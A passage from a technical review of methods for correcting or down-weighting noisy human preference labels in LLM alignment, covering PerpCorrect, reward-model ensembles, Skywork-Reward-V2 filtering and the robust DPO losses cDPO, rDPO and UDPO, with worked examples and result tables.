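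DPO may do well on such data because the surrogate's mistakes follow a pattern. A model can learn that pattern without losing the rest of what it learns from the data, whereas it can fit random flips only by memorising pairs one at a time. If so, PerpCorrect works partly by passing the surrogate's preferences on to the final model. That would explain why accuracy on OASST1 barely changes between 20 and 40% noise. It would also mean that any bias in the surrogate reaches the final model in a cleaner and more learnable form than before.

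### The clean pairs

Kong and colleagues varied the number of clean pairs on Golden HH with 40% noise:

| Clean pairs | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81.40% |
| 20 | 88.26% |
| 30 | 94.21% |
| 40 | 94.21% |
| 50 | 95.43% |
| 100 | 95.43% |
| 200 | 96.04% |

With only ten pairs, PerpCorrect already did much better than plain DPO's 53.15%. It needed between 20 and 30 pairs to overtake rDPO, and using more than 50 added little.

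Labelling fifty comparisons takes little work, but the labels have to be right. If an annotator errs on 11% of pairs, the rate implied by some agreement figures for human labellers, five or six of the fifty would be wrong. The experiments don't include a clean set with mistakes in it, or one from a different source than the training data.

Fifty clean pairs may also be less sufficient than the results on Golden HH suggest. Models reach 97% or more on its test pairs, while human annotators in other datasets agree only 70 to 86% of the time. The chosen and rejected responses in Golden HH probably differ in an obvious, consistent way that a surrogate can learn from a few examples. Preferences that depend on the subject, such as whether a medical answer is accurate, would presumably require more examples. OASST1 would have been a harder test, but the paper varies the number of clean pairs only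 on Golden HH.

### Where probability and preference diverge

PerpCorrect works best when a model already assigns higher probability to good responses than to bad ones, because training on the clean pairs then only has to strengthen that tendency. Golden HH comes from the original Anthropic data, where the 14 public models that Kong and colleagues examined showed this tendency, with average PPLDiffs between −0.11 and −0.20. On SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes, the averages were positive, ranging from 0.001 to 0.105. Reddit voters may reward answers that are funny or unusually specific, which language models predict less well.

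PerpCorrect could still work on SHP, because the averages are small. With β at 0.1, a DPO margin of 1 is enough to lower PPLDiff by 0.05 on a 200-token text. But the surrogate would have to overcome the SFT model's existing tendency, and DPO seldom reverses a ranking that its reference model gets wrong. The paper reports no PerpCorrect run on SHP, although it would have been a good test of the method's main assumption.

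Because PPLDiff includes the prompt in its average, errors are also harder to find in pairs with long prompts. Suppose two responses of 50 tokens differ by 1 in their average negative log probability per token. PPLDiff is 0.5 with a 50-token prompt, but only 0.05 with a 950-token prompt. The threshold of 0.44 from the earlier worked example would flip the label only with the shorter prompt, even though the evidence about the responses is the same.

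Calculating perplexity on the response alone would avoid this. *SimPER* (2025), a training method that lowers the perplexity of chosen responses and raises that of rejected ones, defines perplexity this way. Kong and colleagues don't compare the two definitions. Their version of Golden HH would have shown little difference between them, because they kept only single-turn conversations and the problem would appear in long chat histories.

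### Learning weights from several signals

Li and colleagues object in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* that fluent but false responses mislead PPLDiff. If an annotator wrongly labels one as chosen, its low perplexity makes the label look correct. Training the surrogate on preferences answers part of this objection, but the surrogate can't learn much from fifty clean pairs about which statements are true.

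Their method keeps the labels and weights the pairs instead. A small network, the meta-learner, turns PPLDiff, the DPO loss and the model's uncertainty into a weight for each pair, and it learns how to do so while the language model trains:

1. The meta-learner assigns a weight to each pair in a batch.
2. The language model takes a trial DPO step using those weights.
3. The trial model's loss on a small set of clean pairs shows whether the step helped.
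4. The meta-learner changes in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

This method raises a pair's weight when training on it would also improve the model on the clean pairs, and lowers it when doing so would make the model worse on them. PerpCorrect uses clean pairs to train a surrogate to recognise good responses, whereas this method uses them to identify which other pairs are useful to train on.

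PPLDiff remained the most important signal. Li and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a network's output among its inputs, and found an average contribution of 0.96 for PPLDiff, 0.30 for the loss and 0.24 for uncertainty. A high loss sharply reduced a pair's weight, while uncertainty made smaller adjustments.

At 30% noise on Golden HH, PerpCorrect, which flips labels, has a published result of 95.53%, compared with 95.8% for weighting by PPLDiff alone with the same model. The comparison is rough, but using the signal to flip labels rather than change weights seems to have made little difference in this setting.

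Adding the other two signals gained 1.3 points, so they help against random flips. This result doesn't test the objection about fluent falsehoods, because random flips are no more common among fluent but false responses than among others. Testing that objection would require a dataset in which annotators had fallen for convincing errors.

Li and colleagues also re-ran static and dynamic versions of PerpCorrect on Golden HH and OASST1 with Llama 2 7B. Their conference slides plot the results but give no numbers for either version. In these plots, the combined weights did best at every noise rate, with the clearest lead at 30% and above. The re-run is a useful second test of PerpCorrect, but Li and colleagues developed a competing method, and they again used randomly flipped labels and measured reward accuracy.

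Changes in the model's ranking of a pair during training are another kind of evidence about its label. *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization* (Li, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) considers two pairs for which the model currently gives the labelled ranking an 80% probability. That probability has been stable throughout training for one pair but has swung between 20% and 90% for the other. The paper's method, MetaPO, gives the unstable pair less weight because instability may indicate a wrong label or an ambiguous comparison. It learns the weighting from about 2,000 validation pairs, far more than PerpCorrect's fifty. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 51.6% with MetaPO, compared with 47.5% with DPO. With 500 validation pairs, MetaPO's win rate was 50.3%.

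### Learning weights without clean pairs

In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) try to do without clean pairs. They start from how random flips shift DPO's solution. In the earlier example, the true preference for response a is 70%, but flips reduce its share of the labels to 62%. DPO's margin then settles at log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, when it should be log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

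Weights can undo the shift. If labels in favour of a have weight g⁺ and those against it have weight g⁻, the margin settles at

log(0.62/0.38) + log(g⁺/g⁻)

A ratio of 1.43 brings it back to 0.85. In principle, the right weights therefore recover exactly what DPO would have learned from clean labels, without flipping any labels. But nobody knows the true preference or the noise rate for each pair, so the weights have to be learned.

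As in the previous method, a small network assigns the weights and a trial step tests them. The network takes as inputs the DPO margin and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. Qu and colleagues check whether the trial model ranks responses consistently, whereas Li and colleagues check it on clean pairs. Qu and colleagues reword a prompt by translating it from English to Chinese and back, and leave both responses unchanged. If the trial model favours one response with at least 60% confidence under the original prompt, it should favour the same one under the reworded prompt. The loss measures how far it fails to do so, without using the recorded label.

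The consistency check can detect arbitrary judgements, such as those left by memorised random flips, but it can't detect a stable bias. A model that always favours the longer response would pass, even when that response is worse.

The learned weights separated flipped from unflipped labels when noise was moderate. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, the average weight at 20% noise was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. At 40% noise, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic's dialogue data, also at 40% noise, they were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

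Qu and colleagues also built a version that learned its weights from clean pairs. In four of six settings, the consistency check had a higher win rate against plain DPO than this version did. They suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences, even when all its labels are correct. The same concern applies to PerpCorrect's fifty pairs.

A much simpler rule came close to the learned weights in some settings. It weights each pair by σ(Δ), so a pair counts for less the more the model disagrees with its label. At 30% noise on TL;DR, it won 61.50% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the learned weights won 61.13%. On the dialogue data at the same noise rate, however, the learned weights were clearly better, at 74.00% against 63.88%.

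### Ranking answers and writing them

To measure these win rates, Qu and colleagues had each trained model respond to 800 prompts and used GPT-5.1 to compare its responses with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the same noisy labels. Testing generated responses matters for PerpCorrect because a model can become better at ranking two given responses without becoming better at writing its own.

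Three of the methods in their comparison also appear in PerpCorrect's experiments. The table shows both papers' results with 20% of preference labels flipped at random. Both papers used Llama 2 7B and single-turn dialogues derived from the same Anthropic dataset. The loss rates are calculated from the published win rates and win-scores. Comparisons that were neither wins nor losses were ties.

| Method | Reward accuracy (Kong and colleagues) | Wins against DPO (Qu and colleagues) | Losses against DPO (Qu and colleagues) |
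|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.62% | – | – |
| cDPO | 90.85% | 18.6% | 39.4% |
| IPO | 92.73% | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| rDPO | 95.22% | 44.5% | 19.3% |

All three methods give clearly higher reward accuracy than plain DPO, but only rDPO also gives better written answers. Those from cDPO and IPO are clearly worse than plain DPO's, possibly because both methods hold the margin near a fixed target. This limits memorisation, which helps with ranking, but it may also keep the model's answers closer to those it wrote before preference training.

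The reversal may have other causes too, because the two papers differ in their exact data and training settings and GPT-5.1 has its own biases. Still, the reversal makes reward accuracy a poor guide to which method produces the better model. Qu and colleagues discuss PerpCorrect but did not test it, so it is unclear how much of PerpCorrect's 42-point lead over DPO at 40% noise would carry over to the answers a model writes.

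## Correcting labels with reward models

The correction stage can use reward models instead of perplexity. If a reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, the label may be wrong. This only helps if the reward model is more reliable than the labels it checks, and most reward models are trained on the same kind of labels.

### An ensemble that checks its own training data

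In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, based on Llama 2 7B, on the dataset they wanted to clean, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The dataset has about 170,000 pairs, and they kept a tenth for validation. They trained each model on the same pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged this reward gap over the ten models.

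The ensemble's average reward gap was 9.16 between refusing to give a user a singer's home address and supplying one, but only 0.0027 between two responses that both asked what kind of running routine the user wanted. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap, meaning the ensemble contradicted their labels.

To test whether a low gap indicates a wrong label, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by gap, split them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of those in the highest group. Flipping the labels in the lowest group would raise its agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%, but 500 pairs are about 3% of the validation set, and flipping pairs with gaps near zero would do slightly more harm than good. The method works best on the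 pairs with the lowest gaps, so the user has to choose what share to flip, whereas PerpCorrect calculates its threshold from the fitted curves.

In another test, Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by reward gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made their models much better. Wang and colleagues concluded that the lowest fifth of the data is mostly mislabelled and the next fifth ambiguous.

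This test is weaker evidence than the comparison with GPT-4. The ensemble selected these pairs because their labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained on them will learn the reverse of that pattern whether the labels are mistakes or minority opinions.

### Why noisy labels can expose errors, and which errors they hide

Reward models can detect wrong labels even in their own training data. Random flips shrink the gap that a model learns between the better and worse responses, but the better response still scores higher. A model that has learned only this general pattern therefore gives wrongly labelled pairs a negative gap, because the response labelled as preferred gets the lower score.

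Using reward gaps to find wrong labels stops working once the model memorises individual pairs, because wrongly labelled pairs then have positive gaps too. Wang and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, which limits memorisation. In longer runs, accuracy on the training pairs kept rising while accuracy on the validation pairs stalled or fell.

Averaging over ten models reduces the effect of training order, but it can't remove an error that most of the labels share. Suppose that, for some kind of question, 80% of the labels favour a confident but false answer over a correct one. All ten models will learn to prefer the false answer. The 20% of pairs with correct labels will then have negative gaps, and flipping them would make every label for that kind of question wrong. Disagreement among the models isn't a reliable warning either, because in the experiment it was greatest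 among both the most trusted and the most suspect pairs.

Minority opinions are at similar risk. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The conversion used for the earlier agreement figures turns this into a noise rate of about 24%, almost the same as the share of negative gaps. Both figures count honest disagreement as error, so their similarity does not confirm that this many labels are wrong.

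PerpCorrect's fifty clean pairs at least add information from outside the noisy dataset, which could contradict a shared bias. The ensemble needs no clean pairs but lacks this outside information. One of the methods in *Clean First, Align Later* instead uses a committee of public reward models trained on other data. These models' mistakes are less likely to match those of the annotators, provided that the models differ enough from one another.

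### Flipping, soft labels and adaptive margins

Wang and colleagues used the reward gaps in several ways to train a better reward model. The simplest was to flip the suspect labels. Another was to give pairs with negative gaps soft labels, which set the target probability for the recorded choice below 100%. If the target is 90%, for example, increasing the score difference beyond log 9, or about 2.2, no longer lowers the loss. The model is still trained to prefer the recorded choice, so a soft label limits the damage from a wrong label without correcting it.

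The third technique, the adaptive margin, changes how far apart the two scores should be. (It is unrelated to the DPO margin Δ.) The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − μ)

where μ is the ensemble's average reward gap for the pair. If μ is 3 and the two responses currently have equal scores, the pair's weight in training is 0.95, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary loss. If μ is −3, the weight is only 0.05. On paper, the adaptive margin therefore makes trusted pairs count for more and suspect pairs for less. (The published formula has μ outside the σ function, where it would have no effect on training because it is a constant. This is presumably a misprint.)

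The main experiment compared an ordinary reward model with four others: one trained on flipped labels, one with the adaptive margin, one with both, and one with soft labels and the margin. It tested each model on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed.

The ordinary model and the one with only the margin did best on the original validation labels. Their accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps, just short of one pass through the data, and then declined. On the other two validation sets, their accuracy fluctuated widely, while the three models with flipped or soft labels were stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first two models were fitting the noise. The original validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so a model that reproduces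 those mistakes scores higher on them. Correcting the training labels of a real dataset may therefore lower reward accuracy when it is measured on uncorrected test labels.

They then used each reward model to train a language model with PPO, leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model to see the reward models' influence more clearly. Late in training, the language model drifted away quickly and erratically with the ordinary reward model or the margin alone, but at a steady rate with the other three. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the responses to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 hostile ones. All four modified reward models clearly beat the ordinary one on the hostile prompts, but the improvement in helpfulness was smaller.

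The margin-only model was among the four, so correction can't fully explain the safer answers. Soft labels also controlled the drift without changing any choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was incomplete and that they used only one model size and collected no new preference data.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used reward models to check labels on a much larger scale, but first relied on people to make those models trustworthy. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses that language models wrote. All the human-labelled pairs went into the first stage of checking, so the millions of pairs in the second stage had labels from other sources. The noise is therefore mostly natural noise from automatic labelling rather than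 crowd workers' mistakes.

The first stage starts with a seed set of 80,000 pairs. People verify some of these, which become the "gold" set, and language models label others, which become the "silver" set. The team then repeats these steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the reward model ranks the gold pair wrongly, retrieve up to eight. If it gives the right response a probability of 90%, retrieve only one.
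3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their verdicts.
4. Add the new labels to the silver set, and any new human labels to the gold set.

Step 2 concentrates the effort on the kinds of pairs the reward model gets wrong. The human annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves. Together, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 100,000 in total.

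About a million pairs went through this first stage. The second stage processed the rest without further human work, using the best reward model from the first stage and a separate "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if the gold reward model agreed with its label and either the other reward model or the language-model judges also agreed. Together, the two stages kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

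An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. In an earlier version of the project with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the seed model. Training on 290,000 checked pairs, less than 2% of the collection, was enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model.

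### Reusing the discarded pairs

Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version on the 26 million pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels flipped. It averaged 88.6, a gain of 2.8 points, and did better on all seven benchmarks.

They measured the effect of flipping in more detail on the 16-million-pair version. They also repeated the filtering and flipping without human guidance, using only a reward model and the language-model judges. The table shows the average benchmark score at four points in the first stage.

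| | No filtering | Human-guided filtering | Same, plus flipped pairs | Automatic filtering | Same, plus flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, adding the flipped pairs always raised the score, by 2 to 5.2 points. Without it, adding them lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements that Liu and colleagues took, and had raised it by only 0.3 points by the last round.

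The likely reason is the accuracy of the flips. The team sampled pairs that different reward models would keep or flip and asked people whether they agreed with each decision.

| Reward models doing the checking | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
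| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

With the earlier 8B model, 43% of the flips would have replaced a label that people considered right, so deleting those pairs would have been safer than flipping them. With the two new models, only 8% of the flips were wrong, compared with 14% of the labels they kept. If these rates apply to the whole collection, adding the 14 million flipped pairs would enlarge the dataset by more than half and lower its noise rate from 14% to about 12%.

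That calculation relies heavily on the sample, whose size the paper doesn't give. Liu and colleagues caution that they did not rigorously check the flipped pairs and that some of the discarded labels were probably right.

The two earlier Skywork models were no more accurate together than the better one was alone. They presumably made many of the same mistakes, as an ensemble trained on one dataset would. Other committees of public reward models may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, derived from the same base model or used very similar training data, so six models from such a leaderboard may provide far fewer than six independent judgements.

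### What the human labels contributed

Human checking helped more when annotators had guidance and tools. In an experiment on the first round, Liu and colleagues began with a reward model that averaged 71.0. Adding pairs that people had checked by reading only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when annotators also had a description of the task and of what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. In a related experiment, filtering by language models without human examples gained only 0.1 points.

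The team also had different kinds of annotators relabel the gold pairs. Language models working alone matched the gold labels on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones. People without language-model tools matched them on 81% and 76%. Language models that received similar human-labelled pairs as examples did best, with 93% and 84%. The gold labels came from people who had used language-model tools, so the comparison favours methods that use them too. Still, it supports having people carefully label a small set of pairs and using those labels to guide automatic checking.

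Some of the success may also come from the choice of pairs. Annotators prioritised objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. The models estimated that about three quarters of the pairs were objective, and such pairs usually have a correct label to restore. The results are weaker evidence about correction where people want different things, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may not capture minority preferences.

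### Reward models, DPO and an early precedent

The corrected labels are used to train a reward model, so they affect a language model only through RLHF. Liu and colleagues tested this step by training Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning and averaging its scores on four benchmarks of written answers. The average was 33.2 after SFT, 34.4 after reinforcement learning with the earlier 27B reward model and 40.9 with the new 8B one, which was trained on the 26 million kept pairs. They don't report the same test for the version with flipped pairs, so the 2.8-point gain from flipping measures only how well the reward model judges answers.

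Developers could also use the corrected pairs for DPO, but the benefit might be smaller. A reward model can learn from two bad answers because it only has to learn which is worse. With DPO, such a pair gives the language model no good answer to learn from, whichever way it is labelled. *Clean First, Align Later* points out that flipping the label can't repair a pair whose prompt is vague or whose responses are both harmful.

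Notus-7B, released in 2023 by the data annotation company Argilla, is an early example of label repair between SFT and DPO. It started from the SFT version of Zephyr, an open model, and used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model had rated several responses to each prompt. Argilla noticed that some responses had the highest possible overall score but a very negative written critique, and traced the fault to about 2,000 examples. It replaced the overall scores with the average of four ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the response with the highest average became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response. This changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs, far more than the known faults, so most of the changes came from the new scoring rule. After DPO, Notus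 had a win rate of 91.42% on AlpacaEval, compared with 90.60% for the finished Zephyr model, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34.

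## Loss functions that allow for wrong labels

Relabelling with perplexity or reward models needs a second model that can judge the labels, whereas a robust loss needs only an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The developer leaves the errors in the dataset and changes the loss function so that they do less harm. Three of these losses, cDPO, rDPO and UDPO, build on DPO and assume that labels are flipped at random. Each has a setting for the assumed noise rate, η, which may differ from the true rate, ε.

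Write ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(Δ). Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its margin, so ℓ(−Δ) is the loss the pair would have with its labels the other way round. The two losses differ by exactly the margin:

ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ

### cDPO stops short of certainty

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − η and wrong with probability η, and averages the two losses accordingly:

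cDPO loss = (1 − η) ℓ(Δ) + η ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + ηΔ

Plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. cDPO adds a term, ηΔ, that penalises large margins, so the loss on a pair is lowest where σ(Δ) = 1 − η. If the margin grows past that point, training reduces it. After PerpCorrect, η would be the estimate of the remaining noise, ε′, and the target for σ(Δ) would be 1 − ε′. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this is the same loss as the one with soft labels described earlier for reward models.

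The cap limits how strongly the model can memorise a wrong label, but cDPO doesn't undo the effect of the flips. In the earlier example, where the pair's true order is certain and 20% of labels are flipped, plain DPO settles at a probability of 0.8 for the better response. With η = 0.2, cDPO settles at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because smoothing dilutes the labels a second time. The margin drops from 1.39 to 0.75, so the model still prefers the better response, but less strongly than it would under plain DPO.

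### rDPO cancels the flips on average

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second loss instead of adding it, then rescale:

rDPO loss = [(1 − η) ℓ(Δ) − η ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(Δ) − ηΔ / (1 − 2η)

For η = 0.2, the rDPO loss is 4/3 of the DPO loss on the recorded label minus 1/3 of the DPO loss on the opposite label. Suppose the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 3. Plain DPO's loss with a clean label would be 0.05. The rDPO loss is −0.95 if the recorded label is right and 4.05 if it is wrong. When a fifth of labels are wrong, the rDPO loss averages 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, which matches plain DPO's loss with a clean label.

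The same thing happens at every margin:

0.8 × [4/3 ℓ(Δ) − 1/3 ℓ(−Δ)] + 0.2 × [4/3 ℓ(−Δ) − 1/3 ℓ(Δ)] = ℓ(Δ)

The correctly labelled pairs contribute −4/15 ℓ(−Δ) and the flipped pairs contribute +4/15 ℓ(−Δ). These terms cancel, leaving only the clean loss, so the rDPO loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss if η equals ε.

The error bound mentioned earlier rests on this property. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

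1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d / n)

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of pairs. The first factor, the price of the noise, is 1.67 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. The proof covers a simplified model, roughly one in which only the last layer learns, and assumes that the SFT model's responses are varied enough. For full neural networks, the bound on the parameters' error has an extra term that doesn't shrink as the data grow. The theorem also doesn't show that plain DPO does worse on the same noisy labels, because it bounds only rDPO's error.

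### Why rDPO has no floor

Real datasets mostly have one label per pair, so the cancellation has to happen across different pairs. On any single pair, the rDPO loss can fall without limit. With η = 0.2 it is ℓ(Δ) − Δ/3, which is about −0.95 at a margin of 3 and −10 at a margin of 30. A network large enough to memorise the labels can therefore keep lowering its loss by increasing every recorded margin, including those of the wrong labels. Plain DPO's weight on a pair fades to zero as the margin grows, but rDPO's never drops below η / (1 − 2η), which is one third here. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by assuming the model's scores are bounded.

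The constant extra weight also helps by reducing the wrong labels' share of the total weight. In the earlier example, where correctly labelled pairs sit at a margin of 3 and wrongly labelled ones at −3, the wrongly labelled fifth of the data supplied 83% of the total weight in plain DPO. In rDPO it supplies 46%, so the correct labels still determine the direction of training. The method works while the model is learning a general pattern but becomes risky once it starts to memorise. That risk may be one reason rDPO did worse than plain DPO on OASST1 in the PerpCorrect experiments.

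The cancellation also fails if η is wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and the true order is certain. With η at 0.1, the model settles at a probability of 0.875 instead of approaching 1. With η at 0.3, the average loss becomes ℓ(Δ) − Δ/4, which has no lower bound even with unlimited data. Yet according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a guide to a library of training methods, the user supplies the flip probability for rDPO.

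Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing η by cross-validation, which can work even when the held-out labels are noisy. If a model ranks a share A of pairs correctly, flipping labels at random with probability ε changes its measured accuracy to ε + (1 − 2ε)A, so the better model still tends to score higher. At ε = 0.2, though, a true difference of five points is measured as three, and a bias that annotators share would favour the wrong value of η.

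### What rDPO achieved

In their first experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and they kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They then flipped 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps on the noisy labels, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

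With PPO instead of DPO, correcting the reward model's loss in the same way raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94, while label smoothing raised it to 0.87. Smoothing helped the reward model but not DPO. The test suited rDPO because the flips were random and nearly every pair had an obvious winner.

The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data without added flips. The researchers tried four values of η for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for cDPO. A judge model compared each trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. For Llama 2 7B, DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model's by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%. The three methods ranked in the same order for GPT-2 Large. Selecting η for rDPO alone puts cDPO at some disadvantage, but Qu and colleagues also found that training with cDPO led to worse answers than training with plain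 DPO.

### UDPO and URM

Wang and colleagues (not the team that trained the ensemble of ten reward models) introduced the third loss at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They call it unbiased direct preference optimisation (UDPO) when it trains the language model and unbiased reward model (URM) loss when it trains a reward model. In URM, Δ is the difference between the reward model's two scores.

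They take the distortion of the margin described earlier, reverse it algebraically, and substitute the result into the ordinary loss. A shorter route leads to the same loss. By the earlier formula for random flips, a preference whose true probability is σ(Δ) appears in the dataset with probability

(1 − η) σ(Δ) + η σ(−Δ)

Training should fit this quantity to the recorded labels, leaving σ(Δ) free to represent the true preference. Writing σ(Δ) as e^Δ / (e^Δ + 1) and σ(−Δ) as 1 / (e^Δ + 1), and taking out the factor 1 − η, gives

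−log [(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)] − log(1 − η), with a = η / (1 − η)

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. Dropping it leaves the UDPO loss, which is plain DPO when a = 0.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss, apart from the constant, in 2024 but rejected it as biased. They meant that the UDPO loss, averaged over the label flips, doesn't equal the clean loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because, with the right η and enough data, the model that minimises it matches the true preferences.

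The UDPO loss is bounded above and below, unlike the rDPO loss. For η = 0.2, which gives a = 0.25, the loss approaches zero when the model strongly agrees with a label and log 4 (about 1.39) when it strongly disagrees. The loss is almost flat near either limit, so a label that the model strongly disagrees with has almost no influence on training. The weight on a pair reaches its maximum of 1/3 at Δ = −0.69. The table compares the weights in all four losses for η = 0.2. A negative weight means that training reduces the margin.

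| Margin Δ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| −0.69 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

UDPO and rDPO are closely related, although they look very different here. Both give a label with a margin of −3 about 3.4 times the weight of a label with a margin of +3. In general, UDPO's weight equals rDPO's multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the margin but not its sign. If many labels were available for the same pair, both losses would therefore balance them at the same margin. UDPO gives less weight to pairs with extreme margins, so it does not keep increasing margins that are already large, as rDPO does. The drawback is that correct labels on difficult pairs also have little influence.

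The peak weight shrinks as a grows, so Wang and colleagues also test α-UDPO and α-URM, which multiply the loss by a constant to keep the peak at 1.

### Is it harmless to overestimate the noise?

Wang and colleagues claim that UDPO doesn't need an accurate noise rate, as long as η is not too low. In a lay summary for the conference, they say that the model "still successfully learns the true human preferences" when the developer overestimates the noise. For practical use, they recommend α-UDPO with a = 0.8, which is equivalent to assuming that 44% of the labels are wrong.

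The proof assumes that every pair has one certain right answer. If that is true and the fraction of wrong labels is below η, the best margin is infinite, as it would be for plain DPO on clean labels. A simulation in the paper confirms this, but it uses a single pair with one right answer, so it can't test what happens when people honestly disagree.

For such pairs, the result is different. If a share q of the labels favour a response, UDPO gives it a probability of

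(q − η) / (1 − 2η)

as long as this lies between zero and one. Above that range, the model goes to complete certainty. The formula is equivalent to one in the paper's own appendix. The table shows the probability that the model learns for different shares q, with plain DPO for comparison.

| Share of labels favouring the response | DPO | UDPO, a = 0.25 (η = 20%) | UDPO, a = 0.4 (η = 29%) | UDPO, a = 0.8 (η = 44%) |
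|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 53% | 55% | 68% |
| 55% | 55% | 58% | 62% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 67% | 73% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the labels are clean and 60% of people truly prefer one response, the recommended setting teaches the model that everyone prefers it. Overestimating the noise therefore exaggerates how strongly people prefer one response to the other. Wang and colleagues also prove that it preserves the order of the two responses, a property called classification calibration.

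The reason is clearest as a approaches 1, where the UDPO loss becomes proportional to 1 − σ(Δ), which roughly counts the labels that the model contradicts. Minimising that count amounts to taking a majority vote, and random flips at any rate below one half leave the winner unchanged. A majority vote is the right rule for factual questions with a correct answer, but a poor one for the gold and silver necklaces or for the 39% of pairs in MultiPref on which annotators' preferences diverged.

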